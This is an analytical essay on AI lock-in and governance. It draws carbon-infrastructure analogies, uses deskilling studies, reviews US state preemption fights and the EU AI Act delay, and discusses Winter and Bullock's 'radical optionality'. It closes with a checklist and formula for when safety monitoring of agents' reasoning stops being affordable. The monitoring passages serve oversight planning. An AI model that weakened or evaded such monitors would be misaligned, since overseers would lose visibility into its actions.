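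These people and businesses then had reasons to keep the system going. Cement makers, rubber companies, paving-brick manufacturers and motorists' clubs lobbied the American government for more roads. Companies also tended to invest in what they already did well. Between 1952 and 1995, nearly 90% of American investment capital came from companies' own earnings, so most of the money went to technologies that were already profitable. In Arthur's model, a technology's lead attracts the next adopter, while in Unruh's account it also creates voters, professions and lobbies.

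AI has begun to gain similar defenders, such as the dozens of companies that quickly signed a letter supporting open models in 2026. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and use it to oppose restraint, perhaps with help from persuasive AI systems. People who rely on AI for medical advances or companionship might join them. But he also notes that job losses and misuse could lead the public to favor restraint, and he considers the companies' influence reversible. An office worker in 2026 may depend on an AI system and also fear losing a job to it, so their interest in more AI is less clear than a car worker's interest in more cars was in 1950.

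Unruh described carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and later argued that escaping it might require forces from outside the system (Unruh, 2002).

In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit if their owners ran them as in the past. They assumed that a power station lasts 40 years and a car 15. The total was about 658 billion tonnes, compared with roughly 500 billion in a 2010 estimate. People could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have a 50 to 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Trout, Muttitt and colleagues made a similar estimate for oil and gas fields and coal mines in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*.

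These commitments depend on how long and how heavily owners run their plants. Tong and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to around 200 billion tonnes if power stations and factories ran for 20 years at 20% of capacity, and rise to almost 1,500 billion if they ran for 60 years at 80%. Governments can therefore avoid much of the commitment by closing plants early, if they are willing to compensate the owners or let them lose money.

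### Why chips differ from power stations

*Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, explains that carbon emissions are especially prone to lock-in because the equipment costs so much and lasts so long. AI equipment is also expensive. Four technology companies plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, though some of the money will pay for things other than AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Tong and colleagues valued the world's carbon-emitting equipment at about $22 trillion, which the four companies would take about 30 years to spend at the 2026 rate.

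AI chips don't last nearly as long as power stations. Technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. Suppose owners had bought both chips and power stations at a steady rate for decades and then stopped. If chips lasted five years and power stations 40, all the chips would be gone five years later, but seven eighths of the power stations would still be running. A government that limited sales of new chips could therefore reduce the amount of AI computing within a few years without confiscating anything.

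But a short life also makes an interruption more expensive. Chips worth $100 billion that last five years lose about $1.7 billion in value every month, whether or not anyone uses them. Power stations worth the same amount lose only about $0.2 billion a month. Owners of AI chips would therefore lose more from a six-month pause, even though they could leave the business much sooner.

The buildings, grid connections and power supply for data centres last longer than the chips. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey estimate that data centres could need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. Owners could use some of this infrastructure for other computing, but a government that restricted AI would still face utilities and towns that had expected the growth,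 which makes the comparison with carbon closer.

The cost of stopping also depends on where the harm comes from. Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial plants accounted for more than three quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's value. By their figures, closing those plants would write off about $10 of equipment per tonne of emissions avoided, compared with about $120 for everything else, mainly vehicles. AI's risks might be similarly concentrated. If the uses that posed most of the catastrophic risk brought in 2% of a company's $70 billion in annual revenue, withdrawing them for a month would cost about $0.1 billion in sales, compared with $5.8 billion for withdrawing everything. But the company would have to tell dangerous uses of a general-purpose model from harmless ones, which is harder than identifying a coal plant.

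### Lost skills

Equipment wears out on its own, but people don't regain a skill just by waiting. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to show why people might keep relying on AI even as the results get worse. The benefit of using AI is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn,$$

where $n$ is the number of users, $P$ is the success rate, $C$ is the effort required, and $r$ is what each user gains from every other person who works the same way. The success rate falls as $n$ rises, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging results.

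Suppose someone working by hand gets 90% of tasks right with 3 units of effort, for a benefit of 30. With AI, the same person initially gets 90% right with 1 unit, for a benefit of 90. If widespread use then lowers the success rate to 60%, the benefit is still at least 60, twice the benefit of working by hand. Nobody has a reason to go back, even though a third of the correct results have disappeared. If some of those errors harmed other people, a regulator might well want a return to human work, but by then few people might be able to do it.

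Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how this could happen to one person. The person's skill improves with practice and decays with delegation, and they delegate more whenever AI-assisted work appears to go better than independent work. Their performance can rise in the short run while their skill declines towards a low level, and they can eventually perform worse than if AI had never been available. A more capable AI can make that outcome more likely, because delegating looks beneficial for longer.

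If the share of delegated work stays fixed, however, skill in the model settles at a single stable level. This suggests a simple precaution, such as requiring hospital staff to do 5% of their work without AI. If that work took twice as long, the rule would add about 5% to working hours. The hospital would bear this safety tax every year, but it could then keep operating if it had to withdraw the AI system.

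Both papers are theoretical, but there is some direct evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. If the AI was responsible, giving it up would leave the centres worse at finding these growths than they were before they introduced it.

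### Sudden loss of access

In March 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. Among more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and other European countries, the Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

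However, their later analysis of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term after Italy's ChatGPT ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So the ban doesn't show that programmers were generally dependent on ChatGPT. It had also been available for only four months, and it could do far less than the agents that now write whole programs. A ban today might have a much larger effect, but the Italian data can't show how large.

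Kim, Lee and colleagues warn about larger interruptions in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They define *AI lock-in* as excessive reliance that erodes human skills and leaves people vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They argue that it is already emerging for individuals, societies and countries, and that service failures or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They base their case on detailed scenarios, from individual skill loss to the failure of national infrastructure. The scenarios can help a government decide what to prepare for, but they don't show how likely each failure is.

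The cost of an interruption depends heavily on whether customers have a substitute. A company may already be tied to a particular software platform or cloud provider. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that a company whose software is written by AI agents can also develop a deeper dependence, on the model and tools that produce and change that software. The paper calls this *software production lock-in*. Even a company that owns all its code might then be unable to repair it without the AI.

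*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) is more optimistic about a company's ability to change suppliers. Several providers offer comparable models, and a company that uses AI to write its own software can take the code elsewhere. Switching therefore costs less than leaving a traditional business system, which a company may have organised its data, training and daily routines around. The paper warns that sellers of traditional systems are now adding AI features that make those systems even harder to leave.

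If a regulator withdraws one company's model, customers can switch to a competitor's, which keeps the cost down. They lose that option if the regulator restricts every model above some level of capability. Easy switching therefore lowers the cost of acting against one careless developer but does little to lower the cost of an industry-wide halt, which a government would need if the danger came from the technology in general.

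### Whether richer developers can afford more safety

A company with $70 billion in revenue can spend far more on safety than it could with $6 billion, but growth makes a particular mitigation more affordable only if its cost grows more slowly than revenue. A security programme that costs $200 million a year would take 3.3% of the smaller revenue and 0.3% of the larger. Monitoring that costs a fixed amount per customer request would take about the same share of both, if prices and use per customer stayed the same. A month without sales would cost one twelfth of annual revenue at either size.

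A company therefore becomes less able to afford a halt when it commits more of its revenue to fixed payments, not simply when it grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with $6 billion in annual revenue owes $3 billion a year for chips, buildings and electricity. After a month without sales, it would still have $2.5 billion left that year for everything else. If its revenue grew to $70 billion but it signed contracts for $65 billion a year, the same halt would leave it $0.8 billion short of what it owed.

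The reply is therefore convincing for security, testing and other work with large fixed costs. It is much less convincing for a halt to service, especially if a company borrows against future sales to build data centres. A company could protect itself by keeping cash in reserve or negotiating contracts that let it defer payments during a safety pause. Both would cost money in normal times, and a rival that did neither could build faster.

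Customers may also pay more for safety as they come to depend on AI, even though that dependence can make AI harder to withdraw. An airline that can't operate without a system has a strong reason to demand that it work reliably. But customers' demands help mainly with failures that would hurt the customers themselves.

### Whether adoption is slow enough to leave time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Invention can be fast, but companies still have to develop useful products, and people have to change how they work. If so, governments should have time to notice and correct problems before the economy depends too heavily on AI.

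Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about people, such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis had performed well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to adopt such tools slowly.

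Widespread use of AI doesn't make an economy dependent on it if people use it for only an hour a week. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for just 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

More recent figures partly support them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) both use answers to a US Census question, which show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would use it in a little under five years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These survey answers are unaudited, but they suggest that many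 firms could still give up AI without losing much.

AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. If OpenAI's reported figures are roughly right, its revenue rose almost twelvefold in about two years. Much of the growth may come from existing customers who now use AI far more heavily, particularly in programming. National averages can obscure this dependence, which may be low across the economy but already high at the software companies that keep banks and hospitals running.

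*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators might intervene too late if adoption became very rapid. They had not seen rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and they recommend tracking it. They also point out that regulators can correct a technology without withdrawing it. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. New rules then introduced mechanisms that halt trading, and traders kept using their algorithms.

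Slow adoption also means that restraint would still cause fairly little economic disruption, which is a reason to prepare for it now. That can change, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little for decades while they used electric power in buildings designed for older machinery. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, and from then on they could not have given up electricity without rebuilding. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could stop tomorrow, but stopping would probably be harder for StrongDM, which has already redesigned its work around AI agents and forbids people to review the agents' code.

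## Laws and institutions that are hard to change

A government that wants to restrict an AI system needs a law that covers the system, officials who understand it and somewhere secure to test it, as well as the willingness to bear the economic cost. Legislators can go wrong by locking in detailed rules before anyone knows what the rules should cover. They can also act too late if they wait until a danger is obvious, because a competent regulator takes years to build.

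### Definitions that go out of date

Around 1990, American record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make perfect copies of an album, then perfect copies of those copies. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act required manufacturers to build in a system that let people copy an original but not a copy, and to pay a 2% royalty on each recorder. It applied to machines designed or sold mainly for making digital copies of music for private use.

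That wording left out computers, because their main purpose was something else, and within a few years people were copying music on them. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act also didn't cover the Rio, an early portable player that took its songs from a computer's hard drive. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI write that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better.

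California nearly enacted an AI law that would have been hard to update. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but even ten times as much would have been under the threshold. Had the bill become law, lowering the threshold would have required a new act, which would have taken many months if it passed at all.

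Thresholds based on computing power go out of date too. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with one 27th of the operations, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the two members, a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold, which would help if harmless models began to exceed it. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so Congress would probably have to pass another act to cover dangerous models that needed less computing power.

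Winter and Bullock would prefer to let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can change its definition faster than a legislature can. But they acknowledge drawbacks. An earlier version of SB 1047 had an adjustable definition, and legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Voters also have less control over agencies than over legislators, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can give agencies.

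A legislature can also write rules that depend less on forecasts. An *if-then* rule takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. A *management-based* rule requires companies to control a risk but lets them choose how. Under this second kind of rule, Anthropic could still have replaced its first screening system for weapons requests with the much cheaper later one. But a company may choose a method that doesn't work, so someone in government has to be able to recognize when that happens.

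### How long it takes to build a regulator

Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful, flexible powers takes years, though they don't measure how many. They point out that AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments, that American hiring procedures are outdated, and that the EU faces political pressure to balance staff by nationality. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock consider even the British budget far too small.

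Secure testing requires a place where officials can examine a dangerous model without leaking its weights or trade secrets, and agreements about which agencies and allied governments may see the results. Staff learn much of how to do this testing by practising on models that turn out to be harmless. Legal powers depend on the legislature, and in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

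These delays overlap, so shortening one of them may achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiring takes 12 months, the new staff then need 9 months to set up testing, and new legal powers take 18 months. A government that starts all of this at the first clear warning is ready after 21 months. If the danger arrives 12 months after the warning, the government is unprepared for 9 months. Having the staff and laboratory ready beforehand would cut that gap only to 6 months, because the legal powers would still take 18. Having only the legal powers beforehand wouldn't shorten the gap at all, because hiring and setting up testing would still take 21 months.

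Even a law passed tomorrow would take time to have an effect. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence was granted to hire an organisation, which would have to report at least every six months. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report could arrive two years after the bill became law, even if Commerce granted a licence on the day it finished the rules. Open models would probably match the cyberattack skills of today's closed models well before then.

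A government without suitable powers may still act, but crudely. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of the model's cyber capabilities. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) leaves open whether the danger justified this, but he criticizes the government because it was apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. Better-prepared officials might have found a restriction that did less harm to Anthropic and its customers.

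### The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI

American states have passed AI laws faster than Congress has, and much of the technology industry wants Congress to *preempt* them, or override them with federal law. In June 2025, legislators put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Early versions would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. The final version would have lasted five years, exempted laws that apply to everyone, and covered only states that accepted certain federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

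President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. That November he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order's two main tools are a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws and a rule that makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

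An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the task force relies on lawsuits and the president's executive powers, so its creation didn't change companies' legal obligations. But federal pressure can still affect state legislation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to a state Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, though other factors may have contributed.

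The only state law the order named was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Act imposed duties to disclose, report and prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations about the Act when he signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case, objecting among other things that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

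NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) reports that on 27 April a judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law until he had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. He did not decide whether the law was valid. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Both sides of the argument can therefore cite Colorado. It passed an early law that even the governor who signed it doubted, then corrected it within two years, under federal pressure but without help from Congress.

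Meanwhile, Congress considered several ways to limit the states. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised bill without Obernolte.

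| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, final version of 2025 | Most laws specifically about AI, for five years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | The same three, plus emergency orders |
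| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | An expanded version of the July bill |

### What a national bar would remove

If Congress barred state AI laws without setting federal rules, no one knows how long the gap would last. If, for illustration, Congress had a 20% chance each year of passing replacement rules, the chance that developers would still face none would be about 51% after three years and 33% after five. During that time the public would lose the safety plans that California already requires and the state's protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock add that Congress had never overridden nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

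Bullock judges the June draft harmful on balance, even though it would have provided federal rules, because its bar on state laws reached much further than those rules. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On that reading, the draft would have overridden a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many states' child-safety rules for chatbots. The draft contained no child-safety rules to replace them.

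Bullock worries even more about laws that states haven't written yet. The bar would have covered 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and legislators may want stricter rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". But the draft's bar would have expired after three years, which makes it much easier to escape than a permanent one. Trahan's office gives no end date for the bar in the July bill, but that bar would not affect child-safety laws or most rules about how people use AI.

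Industry groups argue that fifty sets of state rules waste money. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He says such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow.

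Winter and Bullock agree that a uniform federal rule would be better in principle. But they consider the burden on frontier developers almost purely hypothetical so far, because states have hardly regulated frontier development. They want Congress to wait and override only state laws that prove needlessly burdensome. Congress passes few laws, so it might leave a bad state law standing for years, as they partly concede. But the state could also fix its own law, as Colorado did, whereas only Congress could fix a mistaken national bar on state laws.

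Trahan's November outline would set a *floor*, so states could keep rules stricter than the federal ones. Suppose Congress required one audit a year and California required two. A developer that sells nationwide would probably have two, so California's rule would in effect apply to the whole country. Stricter rules could then spread as dangers grew, without waiting for Congress. Bad rules could spread the same way, and a company might still have to meet different strict requirements in several states.

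### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Others are built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The duties were to begin in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

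The European Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. A company that sells hiring software, for example, would have had to guess at the details and perhaps rebuild its product later. European politicians also worried about falling behind. Winter and Bullock quote Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China.

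Critics of the delay objected that people would go without protection for another 12 to 16 months, and that companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies complying in 2026 would have a 50% chance of later having to spend another 6 units to meet the finished standards. Postponement would then save them an expected 3 units, and would be worthwhile only if unregulated systems did less than 3 units of harm in the meantime. The companies get the saving while job applicants and borrowers suffer the harm, so the Commission can't rely on companies alone to judge whether the delay is worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the standards will be finished by the new deadline. If work on them slows because the deadline has moved, Europe will face the same choice again in 2027.

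Some effects of the delay may be hard to reverse. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties applied to most systems already on the market only if their makers later changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the deadline, hiring software sold before December 2027 can stay exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Every extra month adds more exempt systems, and employers will have organised their recruitment around some of them.

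The postponement has little direct bearing on catastrophic risks, because the Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties have a different weakness because the Act regulates models rather than companies. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one with a full set of duties. The EU's AI Office has much discretion over which models count as posing systemic risk, but it can't switch to regulating companies without new legislation.

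Colorado and the EU both loosened their laws within weeks of the date when companies would have had to comply. Pierson argues that laws become hard to change because people build careers and businesses around them, but this doesn't yet apply to a law that hasn't taken effect. Just before a law takes effect, the companies facing the expense are most motivated to oppose it, and few people have experienced its benefits. A legislature that wants a safety rule to last may therefore do better to start soon with a modest version than to pass a demanding one with a distant deadline.

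### The state laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois each have a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three require large developers to publish how they assess and limit those risks, and Illinois also requires independent audits. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Bullock approves of its light requirements but notes that a company can comply with a nearly empty document. His example is xAI, whose description of its precautions is cursory, although Musk often warns about superintelligence. California can't realistically make xAI write more without passing another law.

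New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, which the department could use to demand better documents. Bullock questions how far a state financial regulator can supervise software companies in California. The Illinois law gives no such explicit power. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards that nobody has yet settled for AI, and they are paid by the companies they audit. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

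On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce these promises.

| | How to strengthen it | How to undo it |
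|---|---|---|
| California | A new state act | A new state act, a federal law or a court ruling |
| New York | Some rules from a state agency, otherwise a new state act | The same |
| Illinois | A new state act | The same |
| White House accord | Agreement among the companies and the White House | A company stops complying, or a president loses interest |

Six executives could agree within a week to strengthen the accord, and a company could abandon it just as quickly, much as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The accord could still be useful later, since a company that already has a board committee and an auditor would find a similar legal duty cheaper to meet. It could also do harm if legislators decided that it made a law unnecessary.

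The states are the most likely to keep adjusting their rules. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president told them not to. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states. A federal law would be harder to undo or strengthen than any of these arrangements, so Bullock fears that passing the June draft could have locked in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

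### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's answer is a strategy they call *radical optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend as much as they usefully can on being able to regulate well later. The case rests on four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
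- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Most of the measures concern information. Companies would report privately to the government on their most capable models and publish what they could without revealing secrets. The Biden administration had proposed such reports, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Audits would follow once the reporting worked. Employees who told the government about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

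Under the rest of the programme, governments would fund testing institutes, pay enough to attract experts and keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. They would also help companies protect model weights, because a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign state has already stolen. Winter and Bullock also oppose overriding state laws before a federal rule exists.

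They argue that almost any realistic expense is justified, even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. Those odds can justify a large budget, but not an unlimited one. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year. With a 5% chance of success, that pays for itself if success would save at least $2 billion a year, which is easy to believe of an agency that might help prevent a pandemic or a major cyberattack. At the same odds, a budget of $100 billion a year would pay for itself only if success saved at least $2 trillion a year.

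### Whether it gives governments too much power

Winter and Bullock argue that the powers to test models and collect reports aren't easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies involved. They are responding to the fear that a government with new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. They worry more that a government could use its control of AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. They say this already appears to be happening on a small scale in a contract dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, where the government seems to have used wartime and national security powers against the company for taking a legal position.

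For that reason they suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, rather than widening emergency powers. But the Fable episode suggests that a government without suitable emergency powers will stretch other powers. The FRONTIER Act would instead create a tightly limited emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days, and then for 90 days at a time, with a new finding required for each extension. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

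The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would protect companies from another improvised ban, but it would commit the government to a 2026 definition of imminent catastrophic risk, which requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Slow harm spread over thousands of small incidents might never qualify, however large the total.

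### Whether it underrates present danger

People who think AI is already dangerous object that preparing to regulate doesn't stop anything. They would rather have strict rules now, such as requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they can get a licence. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have been very bad at predicting technology, that developers in authoritarian countries would carry on regardless, and that powerful AI might prevent disasters as well as cause them. They add that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so its supporters lose nothing by backing the capacity to regulate in the meantime.

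Winter and Bullock's last point is their strongest, but it only partly answers the objection. They say that a government can't wait for clear evidence before building capacity, because building it takes years. Passing a binding law can also take years, so the same reasoning supports writing some of the binding rules early. The if-then rules they recommend would allow this. Congress could decide now what a developer must do if its model passes a specified test, and companies would pay little until a model passed. It is hard to choose a test that won't go out of date the way the definition of a music recorder did.

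A government that builds only its own capacity, such as skilled staff and laboratories, also keeps fewer options than it expects. Even an excellent agency can't recall model weights that a company has published. Hospitals may no longer be able to work without a system the agency wants to withdraw, and developers may have switched to designs whose reasoning nobody can read. Capacity lets a government choose among the measures that remain, but to keep a particular measure feasible, it may have to adopt a rule before the danger is certain.

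## Recognising a closing path in time

A government or company can't adopt an early rule for every mitigation it might someday need, so it has to work out which mitigations it is about to lose and how long it has left to decide.

### A checklist for reversal

Four steps are enough for a first answer:

1. *Name the mitigation.* Nobody can track the price of "safety", but a company can track the price of having a monitor read the reasoning of every agent with internet access.
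2. *List what a reversal would require.* The list covers money, time, the people who would have to agree, and the alternatives that would still have to exist.
3. *Track the cost against the budget.* Both have to be in the same unit, such as a share of computing power.
4. *Set a date for action.* After this date, too little time would be left to put the mitigation in place.

The second step shows how different three of the reversals discussed so far are.

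| Reversal requires | Returning to a more readable model design | Withdrawing a hosted model | Withdrawing published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A new training run, then higher running costs | Lost sales, up to $5.8 billion a month for a company with $70 billion a year | No amount is enough |
| Time | Probably months | Hours for the developer, much longer for customers who have let staff go | Unlimited |
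| Consent | The developer, and in practice its closest rivals | The developer or a regulator | Everyone who has a copy |
| Surviving alternatives | Monitoring tools and staff who know how to use them | Competitors' models, or people who can do the work by hand | Defences such as DNA screening |

The loss of one thing needed to reverse a decision can block the reversal, as it would for a hospital that has let its records staff go. Alternatives are easily lost this way because they can disappear without anyone deciding to end them. A developer has to settle the question of reversal before publishing model weights, because tracking afterwards will not help.

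### When cost overtakes budget

Suppose a mitigation costs $C$ today and its cost grows at a rate $g_C$ per year, while the budget for it is $B$ and grows at $g_B$. After $t$ years they will be $Ce^{g_C t}$ and $Be^{g_B t}$. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the mitigation stops being affordable:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(B/C)}{g_C - g_B}.$$

Whether a safety measure stays affordable depends only on how fast its cost grows relative to the budget. A cost that rises by 40% a year stays affordable if the budget rises just as fast.

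Suppose monitoring would need 5% of a developer's computing power, the developer has budgeted 10% for it, and the need grows faster than the budget by 0.35 a year, compounded continuously. The need will exceed the budget after ln(2)/0.35, or about 2 years. If the monitoring system takes 18 months to build, the developer has 6 months to decide. The numbers will still look comfortable at that deadline, because with a steady budget of 10% the need will have risen only to about 6%.

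The developer's decision depends on where the expense lies. If most of it is in building the system, the developer can finish building while it still has the money. If running the system will keep getting more expensive, the developer also has to change whatever is driving up the cost, such as a model design that leaves less in writing. The lead time is then the time needed to make that change.

| Growth of cost minus growth of budget, per year | Time until the crossing | Time left to decide, with a lead time of 18 months |
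|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 6 months |
| 0.46 | 1.5 years | None |
| 0.60 | 1.2 years | 4 months too late |
| Zero or less | Never | No deadline |

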